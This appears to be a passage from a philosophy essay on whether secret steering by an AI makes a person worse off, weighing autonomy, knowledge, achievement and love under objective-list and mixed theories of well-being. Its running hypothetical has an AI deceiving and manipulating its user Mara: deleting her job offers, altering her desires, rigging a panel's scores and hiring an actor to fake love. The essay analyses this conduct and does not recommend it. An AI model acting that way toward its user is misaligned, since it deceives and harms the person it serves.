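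An AI could avoid most of this by steering Mara from infancy, so that she never came to care about running her own life. She would then have no earlier desire to frustrate or abandon, and without the planted desires she would score 16. St. Jules also appeals to the attitudes a person would otherwise have had, which might restore the missing desire. But what Mara would otherwise have wanted depends on who would have raised her instead. If her parents had prized obedience, she might never have wanted independence, and the same steering would not have made her worse off.

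## Autonomy as an objective good

If an AI steered Mara from infancy, so that she never came to care who ran her life, a desire theorist would find little to object to. But an objective-list theorist who counts autonomy as a good can still think she is worse off than Nell. Autonomy here means actually governing one's own life, rather than wanting to or feeling that one does. Some philosophers doubt that autonomy is a basic good, and those who accept it as one disagree about whether Mara lacks it.

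### Lists with and without autonomy

Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, lists autonomy alongside pleasure, friendship, significant achievement and important knowledge. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well‐Being*, gives much the same examples. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, lists autonomy with friendship, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience and health, but doubts that pleasure belongs on the list, because it seldom satisfies people for long. Griffin's list also includes autonomy.

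Other lists include something close to autonomy. John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), lists practical reasonableness, the use of one's own intelligence in choosing how to act and live. Martha Nussbaum's central human capabilities include practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on one's plans. Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), values autonomy as part of developing our capacity for practical reason. Reichlin treats practical reasonableness as autonomy under another name, but the difference could matter in Mara's case. She thinks carefully about how to live, so she may be quite reasonable in Finnis's sense even though the AI determines what she concludes.

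Some lists leave autonomy out. Reichlin quotes Guy Fletcher's account, in which people say they want health, pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement for their loved ones. If that were the full list, steering would harm Mara only by depriving her of one of those five.

Parfit counted being manipulated as a bad, but didn't name autonomy among his goods. On his view, Mara could therefore be worse off than someone who lacks autonomy through bad luck. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food and water to survive. The man can decide little more than when to eat, but nobody is manipulating him, so he avoids one of Parfit's bads that Mara suffers.

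### Reasons for counting it as a good

Hooker compares two lives meant to differ only in autonomy, and the more autonomous one seems to him better for the person living it. A critic could reply that the more autonomous life must also contain more pleasure, friendship or achievement, and that these explain why it seems better. Hooker answers that people who run their own lives also ruin friendships and fail at projects, so the two lives can contain equal amounts of the other goods. If the autonomous life still seems better, he thinks the best explanation is that autonomy is good in itself.

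Mara and Nell differ in more than autonomy, because Mara also has false beliefs and a frustrated desire. To isolate autonomy, we can give Nell equally important false beliefs about something else, such as why her parents moved house, and suppose that neither woman ever cared who made her choices. Some readers will still think that Nell has the better life. Others will no longer think so, and Hooker's argument gives them no reason to count autonomy as an objective good.

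He also observes that we feel sympathy for people who lack autonomy and have nothing to make up for it. He argues that this sympathy makes sense only if we think their lives are worse for them. Many people would feel sorry for Mara, but some of them may be angry that the AI wronged her, or may be imagining how she would feel if she found out.

Hurka's reason for valuing choice is easier to apply. In a passage quoted in Wall's *Autonomy and Options*, Hurka says that someone who chooses among options realises some and blocks others, so she is responsible for what she doesn't do as well as for what she does. Suppose Nell gets three job offers, accepts the one from a school and refuses the other two. Her choice made her a teacher and ruled out being an accountant or a librarian. Mara took the same job without turning anything down, because the AI had deleted her other two offers. Both women teach,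 but Nell has determined more of her life. If the AI had instead left all three offers open and altered Mara's desires, she would have refused two jobs just as Nell did, and Hurka's point about options would apply equally to both women.

Raz's account covers that case too. He describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life, and only part because circumstances shape everyone's life to some extent. She needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Coercion takes away options, whereas Raz thinks manipulation corrupts how a person reaches decisions or forms preferences. Mara resembles a novelist who wrote the sentences of a book she is proud of but whose editor secretly supplied the plot, so she is less the author of her life than she thinks.

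Reichlin argues from ordinary experience. Most people want to make their own choices. Those who at first rely on other people's plans often find a special satisfaction in following their own, and people feel the loss of autonomy keenly in old age or when a democracy fails. He thinks the pain of such losses reveals a value that people had enjoyed without noticing. This is decent evidence that autonomy matters to people, but it doesn't apply easily to Mara, who still feels in control. Someone who moves into a care home or lives through a coup knows she has lost control, and much of what she misses is the feeling of having it.

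### Three accounts of autonomy

Hooker assumes a definition of autonomy because he thinks the question is too difficult to settle in passing. He takes a person to be autonomous to the extent that she has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her value judgements, and she has considered those judgements at least once. If Jack controlled Jill's choices by controlling her value judgements, or severely restricted her important options, she would lack autonomy. By this definition, an AI that rewrites what Mara cares about deprives her of autonomy. It is less clear whether an AI does so if it lies to her about one law school but leaves her with plenty of other careers.

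*Endorsement.* On Harry Frankfurt's account, a person's autonomy depends on whether she wants to be moved by the desires that move her. An addict who takes a drug while wishing that his craving had no power over him does not govern himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), an addict who has no objection to his craving does govern himself, even if he couldn't resist it. On a strict version of this account, it doesn't matter where a person's attitudes came from or whether her beliefs are true. Mara loves teaching, is glad that she loves it, and wouldn't want to be moved by anything else, so on this version she is as autonomous as Nell.

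Critics point out that a person's attitudes towards her own desires can be as tainted as the desires themselves. The AI could shape Mara's attitudes just as it could shape her global desires. If she must also endorse those attitudes, the same question arises about that endorsement. Gerald Dworkin's early work therefore added the condition that a person who identifies with his motives still lacks autonomy if other people's influence on that identification was decisive in the wrong way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explain. This condition lets Dworkin deny that Mara is autonomous, which Frankfurt can't do.

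*Acceptable history.* Alfred Mele and John Christman think autonomy depends largely on how people acquired their motives. In Mele's best-known case, Ann is an extremely hard-working philosopher who has developed her values herself. Her colleague Beth has wider interests and works less. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth the same values as Ann overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and approves of her devotion as fully as Ann does. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth isn't. Since they are now psychologically alike, the difference must lie in how they came to be that way.

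Mara's case is less clear than Beth's because the AI changed her over two years, while the brainwashers changed Beth in a night. Mara had time to notice the change and resist it. On Christman's test, a person isn't autonomous in a desire if she would reject it after reflecting, with at least minimal rationality, on how she acquired it. Mara fails the test if she would be appalled to learn why she prefers the classroom to travel, but passes if she would be unbothered and go on teaching, unless the AI has also damaged her ability to reflect.

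*Independence.* Wall describes someone whose psychology is in perfect order but whose surroundings are controlled by a manipulator, who thereby steers how he uses his abilities. Wall thinks this person isn't living on his own terms, because he is subject to another's will. Mara is in much the same position. Marina Oshana and Natalie Stoljar, among others, think autonomy requires what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls substantive independence, meaning freedom from external constraint, especially by other people, in forming desires and plans. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's account is also deeply relational. But some relational accounts are more favorable to the AI. Paul Benson and others think people damage one another's autonomy by undermining self-respect or self-trust, and Mara has plenty of both.

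| Channel | Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Acceptable history (Christman, Mele) | Independence (Raz, Oshana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or selected beliefs | autonomous | doubtful, since her reasoning may be sound but the AI supplied its materials | not autonomous |
| Arranged options | autonomous | autonomous, if her motives are her own | not autonomous where the AI settled the choice |
| Altered desires | autonomous | not autonomous if the AI bypassed her judgement or she would reject the desire's origin | not autonomous |
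| Arranged results | autonomous | autonomous in applying, doubtful if the success then reshaped her aims | autonomous in applying, less so afterwards |

False beliefs are hard for historical accounts to handle because people can reason well from bad information. The *Personal Autonomy* entry suggests one reason to think ignorance can still undermine self-government. Suppose Mara votes for a candidate to protect her school, but the AI has hidden the candidate's plan to close it. She authorised a vote to save the school, so in a sense she never authorised the vote she cast.

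Arranged options raise the question of whether losing an option to an AI is worse than losing it by accident. Mara would have had just as few options if a postal error had destroyed the same two job offers. Wall thinks philosophers exaggerate the difference between losing an option through interference and losing it through natural events. He allows that unjustified interference also spoils the remaining options, but only in proportion to how much the relationship with whoever interferes matters. Interference by a spouse or employer may matter a great deal, and interference by a stranger hardly at all. Mara relies on her assistant every day, which makes it more like an employer than a stranger. But if the quality of a social relationship is what counts, an AI with which she has no real relationship may do less damage of this kind than a deceitful friend would.

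### When the AI follows her own values

Suppose the AI changes none of Mara's desires, tells her no lies and removes no options. She has always cared about children and learning, so the AI mentions a teaching course when she is likely to be receptive. She could ignore the suggestion without penalty. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) explains why her autonomy might still suffer.

Enoch distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say, from non-alienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments. His example is a diner who keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon. If the cafeteria owner places the bacon below eye level so that the diner will overlook it, the diner keeps both goods. He can still take the bacon, and his lunch fits his commitments. But his having the final say no longer explains why it fits them, since a good explanation of his choice has to mention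 the owner's intervention. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke. The archer has skill and success, but he didn't succeed through his skill.

Mara's career fits her commitments, and she had the final say, but any explanation of why she became a teacher would have to include the AI. Nell's friends and upbringing also influenced her, and Enoch accepts that no choice is free of outside causes. A kind word from a colleague might also help the diner in his example resist the bacon. Enoch is asking what a good explanation would have to include. This is a matter of judgement, and that judgement gets harder as the AI's influence becomes more like ordinary advice.

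### How much autonomy the steering takes

Autonomy comes in degrees, so an objective-list theorist needs to know how much of it Mara has lost. Wall quotes a traditional liberal view that some areas of choice are especially important, including occupation, intimate relationships, associates and politics. The AI has steered her in nearly all of these. Suppose full control of one's life is worth 100 points, with 30 for choosing a career, 30 for choosing a partner, 5 for voting and 35 spread evenly over 350 everyday choices. Mara loses 65 points if the AI steers her choice of career, partner and vote, but 5 if it secretly picks 50 of her lunches instead.

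Wall would add that no general set of weights fits everyone. A man who has built his life around a family farm needs to be able to keep farming, even if many other jobs are open to him. For Mara at twenty, the chance to travel may have mattered more than the choice of a career.

Steering many small choices can do more damage than the points suggest. Enoch imagines you bringing up holidays only after a good dinner, because your partner is then more likely to agree to your favourite destination. One such evening hardly matters, but he asks us to think about a relationship in which almost every interaction is like this. Small choices also lead to large ones. An AI that had picked only Mara's evening courses could still have determined whom she met.

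Hooker thinks that each element of well-being brings diminishing benefits, so a first friendship adds more to a life than a tenth. If the same is true of autonomy, losing a given amount of it is worse for someone who has less to begin with. Suppose the value of autonomy to a person is the square root of her points. Nell's 100 points are worth 10, and an AI that took over all her everyday choices would leave her with 65 points, worth about 8.1, so she would lose about 1.9. Mara has only 35 points left, worth about 5.9, and she would lose all of that value if the AI took over the same choices.

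An AI's secret interventions can also widen someone's options. Suppose that without the AI, Mara would have been too poor to study and would have had to take the only job in her village. The AI secretly arranges a scholarship, which opens up ten careers, and then leaves her alone. She probably has more control over her life than she would have had without it, as the man in the pit would if somebody secretly lowered a ladder. If the AI also steers her towards one of the ten careers, she loses some of that control but could still have more autonomy than if the AI had never intervened. Her autonomy might be 40 points without the AI, 80 with the scholarship alone, and 60 with both the scholarship and the steering.

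More options don't always mean more autonomy, however. Wall gives the example of enticing options, which draw people away from plans they care about. An AI that knew Mara's weaknesses could steer her just by adding an option she was bound to pick.

### Whether the list is arbitrary

Ben Bradley and other critics ask what principle determines which things belong on the list. Defenders disagree about whether to include play, religion and virtue, and they seem to have no way to settle it. Rice replies that pluralists don't claim that the goods share an underlying feature. Hedonists, too, can say little about why pleasure is good except that it is pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that every theory of well-being ultimately rests on reflective judgement. Someone who judges that Nell's life is better than Mara's relies on it, as Crisp does when he judges that R's joyless success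 is worth nothing to her.

Reichlin thinks critics deserve a fuller answer, and proposes that a good belongs on the list if most people want it, most who have it welcome it, the satisfaction lasts, people who overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it, and those who lose it miss it badly. Perfectionists such as Hurka offer a deeper explanation, that things are good for us because they develop human nature. On this view, it is good for people to decide things for themselves because they are by nature able to do so.

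These answers make it less arbitrary to include autonomy, but they leave open which kind to include. Mara exercises her ability to decide every day, and a perfectionist could think this is enough. If a theorist adopts the independence account *because* it implies that Mara is worse off, the argument is circular. The account needs support from other cases, such as Wall's manipulated man or a person whose education left her unable to question her teachers' views.

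### Goods that a person does not want

Objective-list theories seem to violate the resonance constraint, because they count things as good even for people who would never find them attractive. This objection is weak in Mara's original case, because she and Nell both want to direct their own lives. It is much stronger against the claim that a woman steered from infancy, who never wanted independence, is worse off without it.

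Hooker rejects the constraint. He imagines a woman who resents a relationship she didn't choose for years, then realises that it was one of the best things in her life. He thinks the relationship was good for her all along, and would have been even if she had never realised it. Her resentment was bad for her, but that is a separate matter. Wall similarly thinks autonomy benefits even people who don't value it, though valuing it may increase the benefit.

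Defenders of the constraint can reply that Hooker's example is persuasive because the woman eventually comes round. Reichlin likewise argues that most people come to value autonomy once they experience it, so telling them it is good for them doesn't alienate them for long. He accepts that autonomy may be worth less to people who find decisions distressing, and that some may never embrace it. A woman whom the AI had trained to dread every choice might be one of them. Reichlin would still count autonomy as good for her because most people come to value it. Anyone who finds the constraint compelling will ask why other people's values should determine what is good for her.

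A composite view like Parfit's could hold that autonomy benefits only people who both have it and want it. The original Mara would then miss that benefit, while the woman steered from infancy would lose nothing by lacking autonomy.

### Autonomy as a means

Hedonists who treat "make your own decisions" as a secondary principle think autonomy is valuable only for its effects. Hooker's matched lives are supposed to exclude those effects, but a habit of valuing choice may still influence how we react to the two lives.

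According to the *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* entry, Sarah Buss thinks philosophers often confuse governing oneself with other desirable things that go with it. Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good. He would see no value in Mara using hers to join a pyramid scheme. An AI that hid the offer from her would take away no worthwhile option, although it would still be manipulating her. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds his claim too strong. Wall largely accepts the claim but thinks a worthless option can still be worth having, because a person may become more autonomous by deliberately turning it down.

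Wall also describes someone who always gets what she would have chosen, because she would have chosen it, but never chooses. An AI could run Mara's life this way by predicting each decision and carrying it out before she faced it. She would have everything that choosing well could have brought her, but Wall thinks she would still lack control over the shape of her life. According to Enoch, the philosopher Mikhail Valdman denies that this control is valuable at all. Enoch disagrees, but his main reply in that paper is to challenge Valdman's supporters to watch a scene from the comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and insist that the hostess in it has lost no autonomy.

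## True belief, achievement and friendship as objective goods

Someone who agrees with Valdman that control of one's life has no value in itself can still think the AI has made Mara's life worse in some way. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hurka's *The Best Things in Life* lists pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship, but does not list autonomy separately. Mara is mistaken about why her life has gone as it has, and the AI's help may have undermined some of her achievements. In a worse version of the case, the AI could also have faked her partner's love.

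### Being wrong about why

Mara is wrong about a few things and right about thousands, including her pupils' names and what her partner is afraid of. If Nell is bad at geography, she may have more false beliefs than Mara. So if the AI has deprived Mara of much knowledge, what her false beliefs are about must matter more than how many she has.

Hurka (2024) argues that the value of knowing something depends on how general it is. A truth can be general because it covers many objects, times and places, as a law of motion does. It can also be general because you have used it to explain many other things you know. A truth can be general in the second way without being general in the first. Hurka gives the example of biologists studying a pond north of Toronto, who had a tiny subject but could explain a great deal about it. A historian can also use a single battle to explain decades of later events,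 whereas the number of blades of grass on a lawn explains nothing.

Like the battle, the AI's steering would explain other facts, in this case Mara's career, her relationship and her vote. Hurka thinks it is especially good to explain different kinds of things together, as Newton did with falling bodies and planets. If the AI also steers her neighbours, its steering would explain why her town never runs short of teachers and why one party keeps winning. Mara has false explanations for all of this.

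Hurka scores such cases simply, though he attaches no importance to the exact numbers. Each truth you know is worth 1 unit, plus 1 for every other known truth you have used it to explain, directly or indirectly. Seven unconnected truths are worth 7. If one of them explains the other six, the total is 13. If one explains two others, and each of those explains two more, the total is 17.

Suppose Nell's understanding of her own life has this last structure. The truth that she made her own choices is at the top. It explains how she became a teacher and how she met her partner, and each of those explains two everyday facts, such as why she spends Sundays marking essays. She gets 17 units. Mara's beliefs have the same structure, but the top three are false. Hurka suggests that a justified false belief might have half the value of knowledge, and that an explanation linking two such beliefs might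 have a quarter. Mara then gets 4 units for the everyday facts, 3 for the two beliefs in the middle and 3 for the one at the top, or 10 in total. She loses 7 units through three justified errors, whereas she would lose only 1.5 if her seven beliefs were unconnected.

Philosophers disagree about how important it is to understand one's own life. Hooker (2024), in *Fittingness and well-being*, thinks that knowledge about oneself and the people one is close to can matter more than more general knowledge. Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, thinks that what benefits people is grasping subjects fundamental enough to explain a good deal else. He begins with children whom a cult or a totalitarian state keeps in ignorance, and he thinks something very important would be missing from their lives even if they were happy and successful and their ruler were benevolent.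 On his view, Mara may lose more by misunderstanding how her country works than by misunderstanding how she got her job, because the workings of her society might be fundamental enough to qualify and her own biography may not be.

### True beliefs that fall short of knowledge

The AI can also deprive Mara of knowledge without making her believe anything false. In the first lecture, Hurka (2024) argues that a justified true belief counts as knowledge only if the facts that make it true help explain why the person has evidence for it. In his example, a thermometer gives random readings, but whenever you look at it, an angel who wants you to be right changes the room's temperature to match. Your belief about the temperature is always true, but it isn't knowledge, because the temperature doesn't explain the reading.

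Suppose the AI publishes an invented forecast of the local election and then steers voters until the result matches. Mara believes the forecast, and it comes true, but she is in the same position as the person with the thermometer. If the AI had planned the result first and based the forecast on its plan, the plan would explain both the forecast and the result. Hurka allows knowledge in some cases like this, such as knowing that a sheep will be in a field because you saw the farmer leading it there. But he suggests that you also need a roughly accurate picture of the connection, which Mara lacks because she thinks the forecasters asked people how they would vote.

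### What is bad about not knowing

Heathwood points out that if ignorance were bad for people, every human life would be infinitely bad, because even the most knowledgeable person is ignorant of infinitely many truths. He mentions three other candidates for the bad that corresponds to the good of knowledge: false belief, unjustified belief, and belief that is both false and unjustified.

What we count as the opposite of knowledge affects the comparison between two versions of Mara. One believes that nobody secretly directs her. The other has never considered the question, so she has no belief about it. Shelly Kagan, who discusses the opposite of knowledge in *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, holds that false beliefs are bad for people and that unjustified ones are worse. On his view, the first Mara is worse off. *The Good and the True* supports the same conclusion, since it argues that believing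 something false is always bad, whatever the belief is about. According to *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, false beliefs can get in the way of knowledge but don't lower well-being in themselves, so the two versions are equally well off. On Hurka's scoring, the first Mara is slightly better off, because her false belief is justified and so has some value.

According to Mathison's *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018), Hurka also treated some errors more severely, arguing in 2010 that false beliefs about one's own place in the world are an evil and that this is what is wrong with life on the experience machine. Aristotle's mistakes about physics, by contrast, did him little or no harm. Mara's errors fall somewhere between the two. Unlike someone on the machine, she knows where she is and what she is doing, but she is wrong about how she came to be there.

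The difference between the two versions matters less than it seems. A woman who has never thought about AI may still falsely believe that she got her job because she was the best candidate and met her partner by chance. To avoid such false beliefs, she would need to have no view at all about how her life came about, which would itself be a strange kind of ignorance.

Kagan and Mathison both think the worst state is believing something false when your evidence points the other way. Mathison's example is a climate scientist who denies climate change, and whose error is worse than a layperson's because the scientist has more evidence. On this view, if the AI left clues and Mara explained them away, her error would be worse for her than it is now. An AI that leaves no clues makes her false belief more reasonable, so more skilful deception does her less harm of this kind.

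### Three promotions

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) is the most detailed recent account of what makes success valuable. As Kauppinen explains it, an achievement requires a difficult process, meaning one that takes intense effort, and the person must competently cause the result. Unlike Kauppinen, Bradford doesn't require the result to be worth having, but Mara's work meets that requirement because her pupils benefit from it.

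Suppose Mara spends six years trying to become a head teacher. She takes a management course, rescues a failing department and prepares hard for the interview. The AI then alters the panel's scores so that she would have got the job whatever she had said. She meets the difficulty condition for achievement, but her competence didn't cause the appointment.

The case is harder if the AI only persuades a stronger rival to withdraw, and the panel then picks the best of the remaining applicants. Mara's competence explains why she beat them, but Hurka thinks an achievement requires a roughly accurate idea of how one's efforts led to success. He imagines an archer who aims well, but one gust blows her arrow off course and another blows it back. It hits the target partly because she aimed well, but not in the way she expected, so he doesn't count this as an achievement. Mara is similarly mistaken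 about how she won, because she thinks she was the best applicant. Kauppinen, however, thinks the second gust makes the success only slightly less valuable for the archer.

Mara's achievements keep most of their value despite the AI's interference. Hurka scores achievements as he scores knowledge. A goal gains a unit for each other goal the person achieved as a means to it. If the headship is at the top of a structure worth 17 units, the six smaller goals account for 10 of them, and Mara keeps all 10. The department she rescued is still better than it was. She also keeps half of the remaining 7 for pursuing the headship competently.

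In a second case, the AI gets Mara into a school that suits her and then leaves her alone. She works hard and wins the headship on merit. Here her competence did cause the result, and the AI's contribution resembles that of a good careers adviser. Every success depends on some circumstances the person didn't arrange.

But the AI may also have chosen Mara's goal. Kauppinen thinks practical success means competently achieving worthwhile ends you chose yourself, and that desires resulting from manipulation can be alien to a person. If the AI gave Mara her ambition to run a school, she doesn't meet his standard, though she may still meet Bradford's two conditions.

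Mara's achievements can also lose some of their value if the AI does the planning. Hurka thinks complex achievements are harder partly because the person has to keep an overall plan in mind and carry out its steps in the right order. Suppose Mara never had such a plan. The AI interested her in the management course, then in the failing department, then in the headship, and she pursued each for its own sake. She achieved all seven of her goals, but none as a means to another, so they are worth 7 units instead of 17.

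In a third case, the AI was ready to alter the scores but didn't need to, because the panel had already put Mara first. Hurka discusses a parallel case about knowledge. A demon wants you to believe that the temperature is 20 degrees, and would have tampered with the thermometer if the temperature had been anything else. It is 20, so he does nothing. Hurka thinks you know the temperature, because the warmth of the room caused the reading. In the same way, Mara's competence caused her promotion, so the achievement is hers. It may be unsettling that she couldn't have failed, but she didn't know that, and she tried just as hard.

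An AI that removed every obstacle in advance would be worse for Mara in this respect. She might become a head teacher so easily that her success would not count as an achievement. A perfectionist who values only the exercise of abilities might not object to the altered scores, since Mara used her abilities fully before the AI intervened. But achievement and knowledge both require success, as von Kriegstein (2024) argues against one form of perfectionism.

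### Love that began with steering

According to Hooker, two people have a deep personal relationship only if they know each other very well and have strong, lasting affection for each other. Mara and her partner seem to meet both conditions. The AI booked Mara onto the evening course where they met, but it didn't invent her partner's sense of humour or the stories they have told each other since. They are wrong about how they met, but Hooker doesn't require complete knowledge. If a friend had secretly seated two guests together at a wedding and they later married, their marriage would be no less deep.

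Suppose Mara's partner is an actor whom the AI pays to live with her. He remembers her birthday and sits with her when she is ill, but he feels nothing for her. Her life may feel the same as before. On Hooker's account, though, she has no deep relationship at all, because the affection is all on her side and she knows very little about him. If *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being* is right that unhealthy relationships aren't basic bads either, the arrangement deprives her of a good but adds no basic bad to her life. Many people would find that verdict too mild, although they may be objecting partly to how the actor treats her.

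Many cases fall between these two. The AI might have altered her partner's tastes, as it altered hers, until they were attracted to each other. If both now love each other for qualities they really have, Hooker's conditions still hold. The case is worse if the AI has to keep intervening. Suppose it prompts her partner to apologise after every quarrel and supplies the thoughtful messages that Mara treasures. The affection is real, but she loves her partner partly for thoughtfulness that comes from the AI. She knows her partner less well than she thinks, and the longer this goes on, the more of the relationship depends on the AI's interventions.

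Hooker also argues that affection may need to be fitting, meaning that the other person is good enough to merit it. He offers a milder alternative, in which undeserved affection still benefits a person, but less. The actor fails this test as well. Mara's real partner probably passes it, and may do so even with the AI's prompting, since people can merit love without being good at apologies.

### Whether fitting feelings are a further good

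An attitude fits when its object merits it, as admiration fits someone admirable. Unlike Nell's pride, Mara's pride in having chosen her own career doesn't fit, because Mara didn't choose it in the way she thinks.

As with true belief, desire theorists count the fit between attitudes and their objects as good only for people who want it, and hedonists who treat pleasure as a kind of feeling don't count it at all. Hooker argues that on an objective list, this fit matters as part of other goods, such as knowledge, which requires beliefs that fit the facts, and love, which may require affection that the other person merits.

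Teresa Bruno-Niño thinks fitting emotions are good for people in their own right. In her example, as Hooker reports it, Cocoa finishes a beautiful drawing and feels happily proud of it. Cocoa might instead have been glad that the drawing existed but felt nothing about herself as its maker, or merely had a pleasant sensation. Bruno-Niño thinks pride benefits Cocoa more than either alternative would, because it fits what she has done. Hooker replies that joyful pride may simply be a richer experience than gladness or a pleasant sensation.

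Mara and Nell provide a better test than Cocoa, because their pride feels exactly the same. If Hooker is right about why pride is valuable, Nell's pride is worth no more than Mara's, although Nell still has more knowledge and perhaps more achievement. If Bruno-Niño is right, Nell has a further advantage. Hooker's other examples support his view. Yungsuk hears that his distant cousins are suffering and grieves for them. Apart from the difference in what he knows, he seems no better off if the report is true than if it is false.

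Hooker also denies that a joy has to fit the facts to benefit someone. In one example, set three centuries ago, Amir receives letters from his sister on the other side of the world describing a wonderful life. She is actually lonely and miserable, but he dies without finding out. Hooker thinks Amir's joy makes his life better, although some mixed theories would discount it. By the same reasoning, Mara's 40 units of pleasure in false things could keep their value, and her loss would be the goods she lacks.

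### Whether these goods matter only because of something else

A hedonist can say that real love, like choosing for oneself, is valuable because of its usual effects. Rawlette (2010) adds that treating other things as ends may be the best way to get pleasure. People who valued their friends only as a source of enjoyment would probably have worse friendships and enjoy them less. Our discomfort about the paid actor is therefore not straightforward evidence against hedonism.

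A desire theorist would instead explain this by saying that almost everyone wants to be loved and not merely to feel loved. Kauppinen raises a related challenge to Hurka, who thinks knowledge and achievement are both forms of rational connection to reality. Kauppinen asks what a person gains from that connection if luck would get her what she wants just as well. He answers that reason is one of the capacities that make us who we are, so using it successfully is part of our flourishing.

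Kauppinen also tests achievement by asking whether it would be good for him to reach the top of Everest if he felt no pleasure in getting there and wouldn't have minded failing. He doubts it, unless the climb was beautiful. Mara's headship likewise seems less valuable if she takes no pleasure in it and wouldn't have minded missing out, though her pupils still benefit. Her false beliefs about why she got the job seem to matter even less if she doesn't care why. Love seems different, because a woman who says she wouldn't mind if her partner were only acting still seems to many people to be missing something. Anyone who shares all three reactions has some reason to count love as an objective good, and less reason to count knowledge of one's own history as one.

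### Steering that leaves these goods intact

| Channel | Knowledge | Achievement | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or selected beliefs | damaged, most of all when the errors explain other things | intact if the errors don't concern how she succeeded | intact unless they concern what her partner is like |
| Arranged options | she misunderstands how she came to her job and partner | intact if her own work did the rest | intact |
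| Altered desires | she knows what she likes but not why | intact, unless the goal must be self-chosen | intact if both now love each other for what they are |
| Arranged results | she is wrong about why she succeeded | lost for the result itself, though earlier successes survive | lost if the AI stages the affection |

Hidden steering reduces Mara's knowledge in every case, because she doesn't know, or is wrong about, part of her own life. She can still have achievement and love if the AI's influence comes before her efforts and her relationship and doesn't replace any part of them. If the AI introduced her to her partner and then stopped intervening, the relationship would be as good as any other.

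The steering might even leave Mara better off. If she would otherwise have stayed single and drifted between jobs she did badly, it gave her love and achievement but left her with less self-knowledge. An objective-list theorist who leaves autonomy off the list could reasonably think she gained.

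## Mixed theories that require happiness to be informed, autonomous or well founded

On Hooker's view, Amir got the full benefit of his joy in his sister's letters, although she was miserable. A philosopher could instead hold that the joy did him less good than if the letters had been true, or no good at all. Theories of this kind treat happiness or enjoyment as central to well-being but add a condition that it must meet. Secret steering can prevent a person's happiness from meeting that condition without changing how anything feels to them.

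*Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo, 2020) points out that most mixed theories make the extra condition necessary, so happiness that fails it counts for nothing, but that a more lenient theory can let the condition affect how much the happiness counts. If some of Mara's happiness fails the condition, she could lose all of its benefit on a strict theory but only part of it on a lenient one.

### Pleasure in things that are false

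Fred Feldman described a lenient theory called truth-adjusted hedonism. As Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, explains it, pleasure is still the only thing that is good for a person, but pleasure in something true is better for her than pleasure in something false. Suppose false pleasures count for half. Mara takes 40 of her 100 units of pleasure in things that are false, so her total is:

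60 + (40 × 0.5) = 80

Nell keeps her 100. Most of Mara's everyday pleasures are not discounted. When she is pleased that it is sunny, it really is sunny, and when she enjoys the taste of fresh bread, she really is tasting it. If the AI has lied to her about which bakery the bread came from, only her pleasure in supporting that bakery is worth less.

The loss therefore depends on what Mara is pleased about. She is right that she is a teacher but wrong that she became one without anyone directing her. If the AI got her to think more about her pupils and less about her independence, it could move 20 units of pleasure from false things to true ones, and her total would rise to 90 even though the AI would be steering her no less than before.

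Steering can still make her better off overall. Suppose her life without the AI would have contained only 70 units of pleasure, all of it in true things. If false pleasures count for half their full value, the steered life is worth 10 units more. It is worse for her only if they count for less than a quarter, and the theory does not specify how much they count.

A reviewer of Feldman's book *Pleasure and the Good Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complained that such adjustments abandon hedonism's guiding idea, that pleasure is valuable just by being pleasure. Pallies still counts the theory as hedonism because, on this theory, only pleasure is good for anyone. He describes a novice violinist who loves the idea of having the full attention of everyone at a party, but is so absorbed in her playing that she never learns whether anyone listened. On Feldman's theory, her pleasure is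 worth more if the guests listened, but their listening isn't itself a good in her life.

Pallies thinks it is. On his view, whatever a person is disposed to take pleasure in is good for her when she has it, and whatever she is disposed to take displeasure in is bad for her when it happens. Nell's independence is therefore good for her in addition to her enjoyment of it. If Mara would hate the thought of being secretly steered, the steering is itself bad for her, beyond any reduction in the value of her pleasures.

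Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, argues more generally against adjusted forms of hedonism. Every pleasure benefits a person at exactly the times when she feels it. He claims that we can explain this only if there is a basic good that benefits people only while they feel pleasure. But he thinks there must also be a basic good that can benefit them when they feel none. If so, there are at least two basic goods, and no theory that recognises only pleasure can be right, however it adjusts the value of pleasures.

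Suppose Mara and Nell each sit through a dull staff meeting without a moment's pleasure. According to truth-adjusted hedonism, they are equally well off during that hour, because there is no pleasure to discount. Someone who thinks Nell is better off because she runs her own life may well think she is better off during the meeting too. Feldman's defender has to reply that Nell's independence benefits her only while she is enjoying it.

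### Sumner's authentic happiness

L. W. Sumner also started from hedonism but moved further away from it. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), he argued that hedonists are roughly right about physical pleasures and pains and wrong about much else. If you found out that your achievements, or other people's feelings about you, had been a deception, you would probably be hurt and angry. Sumner thinks this reaction shows that you cared about how things were, not just how they seemed. He also held that nothing can make a life better or worse unless it affects the person's experience in some way. He called this an experience requirement. It is weaker than the claim that two lives that feel the same must be equally good.

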